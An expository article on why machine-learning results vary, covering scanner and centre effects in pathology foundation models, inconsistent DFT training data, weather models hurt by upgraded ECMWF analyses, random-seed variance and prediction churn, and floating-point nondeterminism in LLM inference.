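Medical centres differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so it's hard to tell from comparing centres how much of a difference is technical. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) therefore scanned the same glass slides on several machines in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*. They trained small models on embeddings from eight foundation models to predict whether patients with colorectal cancer would have a good or poor outcome, then tested the small models on 2,875 patients from a British trial. A typical patient had one slide from Britain and another that the team had scanned on five machines in Norway.

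With Hibou-L, the predictions for two images from the same patient agreed about 75% of the time. The figure was 82% for Phikon-v2 and 85–91% for the other six models. Even the best model gave conflicting predictions for about one pair in eleven. Some of the disagreement may come from real differences between the two pieces of tissue. But for a patient with all six images, 10 of the 15 possible pairs show the same slide, and so the same tissue.

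In a separate test, a classifier trained to recognise the five scanners from the embeddings of one trial's patients did so on another trial's patients with at least 98.6% accuracy, which shows how consistently the embeddings record the equipment. A hospital with one scanner would get only one prediction per patient, so it would never see the conflict between scanners. A doctor also cannot check a survival prediction when it is made.

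### How well the corrections work

Engineers can adjust the colours of the images (stain normalisation) or remove average differences between centres from the embeddings (batch correction). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that even combining the two did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres in the PathoROB study. BIFOLD describes the reduction in risk as substantial but incomplete.

Changing the foundation model itself seems to achieve more. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten existing models further and raised their mean PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. When a program grouped the original Phikon-v2 embeddings of Camelyon tiles by similarity, the groups partly matched the centres and did not match the diagnoses at all. After the extra training, the groups matched the diagnoses much better and the centres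 hardly at all, although the training had included none of those centres. Results on other benchmarks mostly improved slightly, with the average score on a collection of slide-level tasks, for example, rising from 54.9 to 56.6. The method helped some models much less than others. On Camelyon, the original Phikon's index rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, still well below the break-even point. Most of the team work for Waiv, a company that develops such models.

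Henriksen and colleagues left the foundation models unchanged and corrected the small models trained on them. During training, they showed each small model two scans of the same slide and added two penalties to its loss, one for differences between the embeddings and one for differences between the final predictions. Agreement between images of the same patient rose above 93% for six of the eight foundation models. In a second task, predicting whether an early cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement rose from 80% to 97% for the small model trained on Virchow2. That model's chance of ranking a patient whose cancer had spread as higher risk than one whose cancer had not also rose, from 63% to 73%.

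Most of the gain in agreement came from the penalty on predictions. Making the embeddings alike was not enough by itself, and the researchers suggest that later layers can amplify any remaining technical differences. Too large a penalty reduced accuracy, and the best size varied a lot between models and tasks. The method requires slides scanned on two machines, but only for training.

Researchers disagree about whether it is possible to remove a centre's signature without losing medical information. De Jong and colleagues doubt it, because centres treat different patients and so their signatures overlap with real medical differences. A correction that erases every difference between a cancer hospital and a screening clinic could also erase some evidence of cancer. Scanning the same slide on two scanners avoids this problem for scanner effects, since any difference between the images has to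 be technical, but it does not help with differences in how hospitals select their patients.

### Quantum-chemistry data that depend on the program

In chemistry and materials science, software often computes the values that models are trained to predict. Machine-learning interatomic potentials, for example, use the positions of atoms to predict the energy of the arrangement and the force on each atom. Measuring enough of these values in a laboratory would be impractical, so developers compute them, usually with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave. The National Academies committee accepts synthetic data of this kind if they come from validated simulators and developers document their origin.

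A DFT calculation involves several choices:

- The functional is a formula that approximates how electrons interact.
- The basis set is the collection of mathematical functions from which the program builds up the electrons' distribution.
- The grid is the set of points in space at which the program evaluates certain integrals.
- The convergence threshold determines when the program stops refining its answer.

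Each choice changes the computed energy $E$, and usually the forces too, because the force on atom $i$ is the negative slope of the energy with respect to the atom's position, $F_i = -\partial E/\partial r_i$. A constant error in the energy does not affect the forces, but an error that varies with the atoms' positions does.

Even a constant difference between two programs matters when someone mixes their data. Suppose program B puts the energy of every molecule 0.1 electronvolts higher than program A. For a reaction that turns one molecule into one other, both programs give the same reaction energy because the difference cancels. But if the starting molecule's energy comes from A and the product's from B, the reaction energy is wrong by 0.1 electronvolts. If, say, most of the bromine compounds came from B, a model trained on both data sets could learn the difference as if it were an effect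 of bromine.

Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, examined seven widely used collections of molecular data, which developers had computed with four programs and five functionals, counting corrections for weak attraction between molecules. Some collections also mix basis sets. ANI-1x has two parts with different basis sets, and AIMNet2 includes older data from its predecessors, computed with smaller basis sets.

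The researchers first used a simple physical check. Moving a whole molecule through empty space does not change its energy, so the forces on its atoms must add up to zero:

$$\sum_i F_i = 0$$

If they don't, the calculation contains a numerical error. The researchers set a limit of 1 meV/Å (0.001 electronvolts per ångström) per atom. They then recomputed the forces for 1,000 configurations from each of four collections, using the same functional and basis set but stricter settings.

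| Data set | Configurations within the limit | Typical difference from recomputed forces (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x, larger basis set | 0.1% | 33.2 |
| AIMNet2 | 42.8% | 4.8 |
| Transition1x | 60.8% | 26.9, or 4.0 without outliers |
| SPICE | 98.6% | 1.7 |

For comparison, the best general-purpose potentials have reported force errors of about 10 meV/Å. In ANI-1x, the data with the smaller basis set had negligible net forces. Net forces were greater in the data with the larger basis set, which the dataset's developers had intended to be more accurate.

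In ANI-1x, AIMNet2 and Transition1x, the net forces came from a time-saving approximation called RIJCOSX in older versions of the program ORCA, and they disappeared when it was switched off. In version 6.0.1, the approximation no longer produced noticeable net forces, but individual forces still differed by up to several meV/Å depending on whether it was on. Data from the new version would therefore pass a check for net forces while still containing part of the error. The researchers also found that ORCA 6.0.1's values for a standard correction for weak attraction differed from those of two other programs, so they had to leave that correction out when they compared forces for SPICE.

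The same check is useful for solids. In one part of OMAT24, a materials dataset, 65% of configurations had net forces above the limit because the convergence threshold was too loose. Net forces were negligible in a tenth of another dataset, MPTrj.

Errors in the training data also affect how accurate a model appears to be. If they are random and unrelated to the model's own errors, the measured error on test data is

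$$\text{measured error} = \sqrt{(\text{model error})^2 + (\text{data error})^2}.$$

A model whose true error is 10 meV/Å would have a measured error of about 10.1 on data as good as SPICE and 34.7 on data like ANI-1x. Here the data make the model look worse than it is, which a team would probably notice. But errors that come from a program's settings may follow a pattern. In SPICE, differences above 50 meV/Å often occurred in structures with bromine or iodine. If such errors are regular enough for a model to learn, and the test data contain them too, a model that reproduces them will look better than it is.

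Finding these errors took a physical check and new calculations. The developers had reported the functional, basis set and program for every collection, so Kuryla and colleagues could list them, but this documentation alone would not have revealed the errors.

### Weather models and upgraded inputs

Weather forecasts start from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines recent observations with a short earlier forecast. A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to past decades. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that covers every hour since 1940. ERA5 is not available in real time, so live forecasts have to start from the operational analysis, which ECMWF upgrades regularly.

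*AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026), a report on an ECMWF model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, compares ERA5 with the centre's current operational analysis. ERA5 uses a version of the centre's forecasting software from around 2016, with a resolution of about 31 kilometres, while the operational analysis uses a much newer version with a resolution of about 9 kilometres. ERA5 also takes sea-surface temperatures and sea ice from outside sources once a day, whereas the operational analysis adjusts them together with the atmosphere. ERA5 is not uniform over time either. It is too warm in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006, and the model's developers replaced those data with a corrected version.

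In an early test, *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast scored very similarly whether their forecasts started from ERA5 or from the operational analysis. It called the shift between the two sources "manageable". The test used the operational analysis of the time, so it could not cover later upgrades.

ECMWF's own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), went into regular service on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it outperformed the centre's physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. Later it began to predict blobs of rain, which forecasters nicknamed "rain pox", far from any real weather system. In a presentation, ECMWF (2026) traced the problem to a new version of the physics-based system that had changed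 the soil moisture in the analysis. AIFS had learned a physically false relationship between soil moisture and rain, which had caused no visible trouble while soil moisture kept its usual pattern. ECMWF corrected the soil moisture and retrained the model.

Much like the colour rule in the two-hospital example, the model had learned to use a clue that worked only while the source stayed the same. The blobs were easy to see on a map, but a small uniform shift in temperature would not have been.

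A larger change followed in 2026. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) describes a new version of the physics-based system with a new ocean and sea-ice model and a closer link between ocean and atmosphere. In a presentation about the upgrade, ECMWF listed the operational analysis as affected and reanalyses as unaffected. The inputs to AI models would therefore change while the ERA5 data they were trained on stayed the same.

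ECMWF measured the effect on five AI models by starting their forecasts from the new analysis. *Farewell to the external AI models*, published by ECMWF, reports that Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet performed about as well as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS 1.1 became worse, and that GraphCast changed most. The comparison covered forecasts of one to ten days over the northern hemisphere, for the height of a pressure level in the middle of the atmosphere and the temperature lower down.

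The three models whose forecasts got worse had been fine-tuned, which means they had a second round of training meant to produce the best possible forecasts. ECMWF's explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to the exact analysis it starts from. Suppose the old analysis was 0.3 degrees too cold over some stretch of ocean. A fine-tuned model could learn to add 0.3 degrees there. After an upgrade removed the error from the analysis, the model would still add 0.3 degrees, and its forecast would be too warm. The explanation is plausible, but five models are too few to rule out other differences between the two groups as the cause.

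ECMWF knew about the loss because it tested for it. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* describes several ways ECMWF tried changing the training of its own models. The centre introduced new versions of them with the upgrade on 12 May 2026, and stopped running the experimental models from other developers the same day. People who run GraphCast or Aurora themselves on ECMWF's analyses still get forecasts in the usual format, with no error message to show that the input has changed.

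Another option is to adapt the model's input. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that learns a small adjustment to the atmospheric state from six hours earlier, without changing the forecasting model's weights. The model then forecasts from the adjusted state. This could save a centre from retraining its model after every upgrade, but someone would still have to notice the upgrade and train a new adjustment.

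### Whether more varied sources help

Many developers would respond to these problems by collecting data from more sources. The reasoning, according to *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, is that a model trained on data from many laboratories, scanners and stains should depend less on any one of them. The article also describes the evidence as mixed.

Some of the evidence is favourable. In the PathoROB study, larger models trained on more diverse data were among the best, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found several foundation models encouragingly robust when researchers deliberately varied the stain and scanner. Results improved further when the training data for the task included a few slides with varied stains.

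The number of slides cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the tests by Grisi and colleagues, Hibou-L had the lowest median margin on Camelyon, although it was trained on more than a million slides. Midnight-12k, trained on 12,000 slides from TCGA, came first on the other two main sets of images. One of those sets consists of TCGA images, which probably helped, but Midnight-12k still led on the other after the researchers left out the TCGA cases. They also tested DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs. On Camelyon, its median margin was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was worse than all of them at recognising tumours. Training on tissue can evidently make a model much better at recognising both tumours and the hospital an image came from.

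The two-hospital example suggests why more sources don't always help. Suppose a team has 20 hospitals, and ten of them send 90% cancer images while the other ten send 10%. A model that can recognise all 20 still scores 90% without using any information about the cells. If each hospital sends equal numbers of cancer and healthy images, recognising the hospital doesn't help the model predict cancer. A model trained on a particular task therefore needs each source to contain the full range of answers. The developers of a foundation model can't ensure this, because later users choose their own data.

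Weather data can also differ by software version. Schloer and colleagues fine-tuned AIFS-SUBS on a shuffled mixture of ERA5 and operational analyses from several versions to help it cope with new ones. They also built a companion model that uses only ERA5, so it does not depend on the operational analysis in the same way. Training on a variety of past versions may not prepare a model for an unusually large upgrade. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes the forerunner of ECMWF's ensemble model, which produces many possible forecasts at once. Its developers fine-tuned the forerunner on operational analyses from 2016 to 2023, a period with several upgrades, yet ECMWF reports that the 2026 upgrade also harmed the first operational version of the ensemble model.

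In chemistry, stricter settings can make data from different sources compatible. When Kuryla and colleagues recomputed the SPICE sample with tight settings in two unrelated programs, the typical difference in forces was only 1.5 meV/Å. Researchers could pool data from the two programs with little risk if both programs used the same functional and basis set.

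## How random choices in training change individual predictions

Two training runs with the same data and code usually produce different models, because several steps of training depend on chance. The models tend to have similar overall accuracy, but they can give different answers to many individual questions.

### Random steps in training

Most runs depend on at least some of these random choices:

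- The program sets the initial weights to random values.
- It shuffles the data. The software for the Pythia language models shuffles documents before joining them into sequences of fixed length, so each seed produces different sequences as well as a different order.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them.
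- The training set is itself a sample. A laboratory that happened to test other molecules would have trained its model on different data.

Fixing only the initial weights or only the data order does little to reduce the variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a test with small language models, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and added up, the last figure would be about $\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2} \approx 0.0105$.

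An earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen helps explain this. They changed a single bit in a network's starting weights, and the resulting models disagreed as much as models from different seeds. Jordan (2023) replicated this result in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, although it depended on the length of training. Training evidently amplifies tiny differences. Even runs with the same nominal seed can differ, by up to 0.0029 in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026). Differences in rounding, covered in the next section, are one possible cause.

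### Why many models fit the same data

A large network often has more weights than the training data can pin down, much as one equation cannot determine two unknowns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. The number of infected people $I$ in a population of $N$ changes at the rate

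$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{I S}{N} - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so $S \approx N$ and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data reveal only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 days. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 4.5%. Which forecast a fitting program returns depends on its starting guess for $D$.

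D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other data. Their 2022 paper is the usual reference for this argument, but the idea is older. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) lists related terms, including the "Rashomon effect", which goes back to a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman.

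When a training procedure is underspecified, several rules fit the training data equally well, so different runs can learn different ones. This differs from the two-hospital example, where the colour rule improved predictions on the training data, so every run would tend to learn that shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Accuracy on heavily pixelated versions averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings. The copies got only 26% of the ObjectNet images right, so much of that disagreement was between two wrong answers.

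In another experiment, the researchers took one model pretrained on 300 million images and fine-tuned it 30 times, which is closer to how people use foundation models. These versions disagreed less, on 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of ObjectNet images. Starting from the same pretrained weights seems to reduce the variation but not eliminate it.

The results for medical models were less uniform. Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. For a model that classifies skin conditions, chance could explain most of the extra variation between skin types, with one possible exception.

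### Lucky seeds and real differences in quality

Later work by Jordan found that most of the apparent variation in accuracy between training runs came from the limited size of the test. Jordan trained a small image network 60,000 times, and accuracies ranged from below 94% to above 95%. To check whether the best runs had produced better models, Jordan split the test images in half. The runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. Jordan estimated that true accuracy on new images of the same kind had a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points across runs.

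Accuracy varied much more on images unlike the training data, such as sketches of objects. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found real differences between their 50 models on ObjectNet but not on ordinary photographs. Accuracy also varied when fine-tuning was unstable. For example, the true accuracy of the larger version of the language model BERT had a standard deviation of about 2 points on one task.

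Equally good networks can still give different answers for the same input. About 36% of Jordan's fully trained networks classified one test image correctly, so the seed largely determined whether a network got that image right.

### Prediction churn

Prediction churn is the share of cases on which two models give different answers. For $n$ cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and models A and B,

$$\text{churn} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_A(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_B(x_i)\right],$$

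where $\hat{y}_A(x_i)$ is model A's answer and the bracketed term counts as 1 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise.

In a yes-or-no task, two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If their error rates are $e_A$ and $e_B$, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of cases, then

$$\text{churn} = e_A + e_B - 2b.$$

Suppose both models are 90% accurate. Their churn can be anything from 0% to 20%:

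| How the errors overlap | Both models wrong | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 10% | 0% |
| Independent errors | 1% | 18% |
| No errors in common | 0% | 20% |

Readers cannot distinguish these situations using only the two accuracies. Churn is at least the difference between the accuracies, which is zero here.

### Flipped predictions in chemistry

Churn causes practical problems in chemistry, where laboratories use models to decide which molecules to make or test. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how many predictions change when a model learns from a different sample of training data. Of 17 data sets, they kept the nine that had adequate test sets and on which the model clearly did better than always guessing the more common answer.

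The researchers simulated new samples by bootstrapping. From a training set of $N$ molecules, they drew $N$ at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Each sample repeats some molecules and omits about 37% of them, so two samples have only about 40% of the original molecules in common. For each data set, they trained ten small networks on different samples and compared all 45 pairs on the same test molecules.

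| Task | Training examples | Average accuracy | Typical accuracy difference between two runs | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 1,300 | 86.7% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| Causing mutations (AMES) | 4,658 | 77.9% | 1.6 points | 15.2% |
| Blocking the enzyme BACE | 968 | 77.9% | 1.8 points | 16.1% |
| Heat stability of porous crystals | 1,251 | 71.8% | 1.5 points | 21.8% |

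Across the nine tasks, churn ranged from 8.0% to 21.8%, while accuracy typically differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points. In the most unbalanced tasks, predictions for the rarer class changed two to four times as often as other predictions. That matters because the rarer class often contains the molecules a laboratory is looking for.

Three common methods for stabilizing a model's predictions did not help consistently. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks with different initial weights. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and averages repeated predictions, and stochastic weight averaging combines weights from several points in one run. All three average over randomness in the network but keep the data sample fixed, so the result still depends on which molecules the sample contains. Deep ensembles of five networks changed churn by less than one point in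 eight tasks, but reduced it by 4.6 points for the porous crystals.

Bagging, which also averages five networks but trains each on its own bootstrap sample, worked much better. It reduced churn by 40–54% in every task without lowering accuracy, but took five times as much compute to train. Prastalo and Jablonka also proposed training two networks together on different samples, with a penalty when their predictions differ. This "twin-bootstrap" method reduced churn on BACE from 16.1% to 5.7%, and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across the tasks.

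A laboratory can also use churn to choose which predictions to check. The 30% of predictions that looked least stable after one extra retraining included 48–83% of the flips. The paper's introduction gives a range of 58–100% for one extra retraining, but according to the detailed results, that range requires all ten retrainings.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a routine update, which usually adds data to the old set instead of replacing much of it. The main experiments also used small networks trained from scratch. On ChemBERTa, a model pretrained on molecules, the twin method lowered accuracy by 11 to 18 points with its original penalty. A weaker penalty preserved accuracy and still reduced churn. But these remedies act on fine-tuning, so they cannot average out the random choices in a single pretraining run.

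### Repeated pretraining of language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs. It added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches.

Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less so. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa,

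$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two science tests, kappa settled at about 0.5. With four options that the models choose equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of questions. Churn would then be 37.5%.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss and drops in accuracy. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model. Statistics of their weights began to look unusual long before their scores fell, but this was not a useful early warning because reliable predictions of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

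Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with five of the seeds assigned to each next token. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest hardly did. Predictions of frequent words and of function words such as "the" became fairly similar. For rare words, the models ended up less alike than they had been before training. The sample was only 4,662 tokens, but the result suggests that predictions of specialised scientific terms may be especially sensitive to the seed.

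A seed can also determine whether a model learns a skill at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Pythia models on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while others of the same size learned it suddenly at different points in training. At each of the two largest sizes, the model learned it with all ten seeds.

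In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models at Meta of a more realistic size, with seven billion parameters each. They kept the data order fixed and varied only the initial weights.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
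| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

The spread was greatest on the smallest tests, as Jordan's results would suggest. For a two-option test with error rate $e$ and $n$ questions, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{e/2n}$ even when all the models are equally good. For COPA, the formula gives 3.3 points, which is more than the measured 2.04, so the COPA scores are no evidence that some of the ten models were better than others.

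Other studies report similar spreads. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that random choices could shift the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters by 2–4% on individual benchmarks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across three seeds. The two results are consistent because averaging over many tests cancels out much of the noise.

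### Why nobody knows the spread of the largest models

Because of the cost, developers almost never train their largest models twice. A developer that could afford to repeat its largest run would usually gain more from a bigger model or a longer run. Cost also led Van der Wal and colleagues to stop at 410 million parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so Meta's ten runs, at only 210 billion tokens each, together used about as much compute as Argonne's single AuroraGPT-2B run.

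Results from small models aren't enough to tell what happens at the largest sizes. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models became more alike, and Baherwani and colleagues found that they acquired skills more reliably. But both outliers in *PolyPythias* occurred at its largest size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that when a model is only just large enough for a skill, scores across seeds should fall into two clusters, one for runs that learned the skill and one for runs that didn't. If harder skills have higher thresholds, two runs of a very large model could still differ in what they can do.

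Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, and repeating it can change how models compare. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) compares several chest X-ray models, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked images with a disease above those without. With the seed used for the main results, CheXWorld and RadJEPA each scored 0.616. Over three more seeds, RadJEPA's score barely changed, but CheXWorld's averaged 0.579. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of the 1,000-question test, and the researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small to measure.

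### Stable answers can still be wrong

A model can have low churn and still be wrong. For example, a model that answers "yes" to every question has no churn. In the chemistry results, the average error rate on BACE was 22.1% and churn was 16.1%, so by the formula above two models were both wrong on about 14% of the molecules. Nearly two-thirds of one model's errors were therefore also errors of the other, and comparing the two models' predictions would not reveal them. By the same calculation, the share of errors in common was more than 60% on each of the nine tasks.

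*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) distinguished stability from correctness in trained language models. The study gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of results comparing gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes, and asked them to select genes by statistical criteria such as the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the selected genes). Each model answered each prompt ten times.

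The study compared two lists of genes, $A$ and $B$, by the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Repeated answers were almost always identical, with an index at or near 1. Agreement with a reference list from standard statistical software was much less consistent:

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
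|---|---|---|---|
| Select genes with a rate up to 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Select genes with a rate above 0.05 and up to 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Choose the best 20 of 127 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Some of these scores are less informative than they look. No gene in the table had a rate of 0.05 or below, so the right answer to the first task was an empty list. Claude scored zero, so it must have listed genes that did not qualify, although Riasat describes the score as a failure to find the significant genes. In the third task, the models were asked to consider both effect size and statistical evidence, but the reference ranked genes by the evidence alone, so a low score could reflect a reasonable ranking.

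The second task is a fairer test because its criterion is exact. Gemini's list included all 35 genes in the reference. An index of 0.28 would fit a list of all 127 borderline genes, which had rates up to 0.15, so Gemini may have consistently applied the wrong cut-off.

Riasat also compared two wordings of the ranking prompt, one of which told the models to rank mainly by effect size. Claude's list did not change. Riasat interpreted changes in other models' lists as sensitivity to wording, but those models may have been following the instruction about effect size.

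The study covers one data set and three models from late 2025. It ran the models at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, so stable answers were likely and the ten repeats were not independent attempts. The clearest result comes from another ranking task and can be checked without a reference list. In each run, Claude returned 20 gene names that did not appear in the table. Repeating the question did not expose this error, but searching the table would have.

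## How rounding and batch size change a model's answers

A finished model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though its weights are fixed and the temperature is set to zero. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends on the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that benchmark evaluations, regression tests (checks that an update has not broken anything) and the use of one model to grade another all rely on repeatable answers.

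### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis from September 2025, gives an example with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but only three digits fit, so the computer stores 1,250. Any addition can lose digits in this way, and how much it loses depends on the order. In an extreme case,

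$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \quad \text{but} \quad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

This calculation uses a 64-bit format. The numbers this format can represent around $10^{20}$ are more than 16,000 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true answer of zero.

Language models use shorter number formats to save memory and time. Each format has one bit for the sign and divides the remaining bits between the exponent, which determines the range, and the fraction, which determines the precision.

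| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | about 66,000 |
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |

According to Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, bf16 became the standard for training because its range is wide enough that values are rarely too large or too small to store. But it has an eighth of fp16's precision.

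Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the effect by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which bf16 rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 instead, adding 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In fp32, both orders give the same result.

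### From a busy server to a different answer

To produce one token, a model computes many long sums, mostly as part of matrix multiplications. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, which changes from step to step as requests arrive and finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) shows how the batch can affect the sum of a row of four numbers. If the batch contains only that row, the numerical library splits the work between two processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch contains four rows, each processor can take whole rows, and the library computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. For the numbers 1, 0.001, 0.0016 and 0.0027, with rounding to bf16 after every addition, the first method gives 1.0078 and the second gives 1.

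Such differences pass through the model's layers and slightly change the probabilities of the next token. The most probable token usually stays the same, but Yuan and colleagues recorded a case where it changed. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After such a change, the texts diverge because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

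In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, repeated them under normal batching, and compared the 512-token answers. Typically, the two answers to a request matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most had almost no matching tokens before the next difference.

Larger batches do not necessarily change a model's answer more. In a test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model gave the same answer whether the prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32 or 128, but in a batch of eight the answer changed at token 58.

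### Eighty answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of zero. The 1,000 completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct because Queens is part of New York City. The lab counted differences in the text but did not check whether some versions contained more errors than others.

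Thinking Machines Lab points out that in the programs that produce text, the order of addition doesn't normally depend on chance. Libraries can combine partial results in a fixed order with little loss of speed, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives bitwise identical results every time. Many engineers had blamed differing results on parallel threads, and Yuan and colleagues also attributed the order to thread scheduling. The lab agrees that this happens in some programs, where thousands of calculations run on a chip at the same time and each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes.

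A server that received exactly the same requests would therefore return the same answers. But users don't control what other people ask, so the batch size varies unpredictably for each user. The lab expects the same problem on other kinds of processor, because it comes from how libraries adapt to batch size. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and hardware directly, so their experiments don't depend on the thread explanation.

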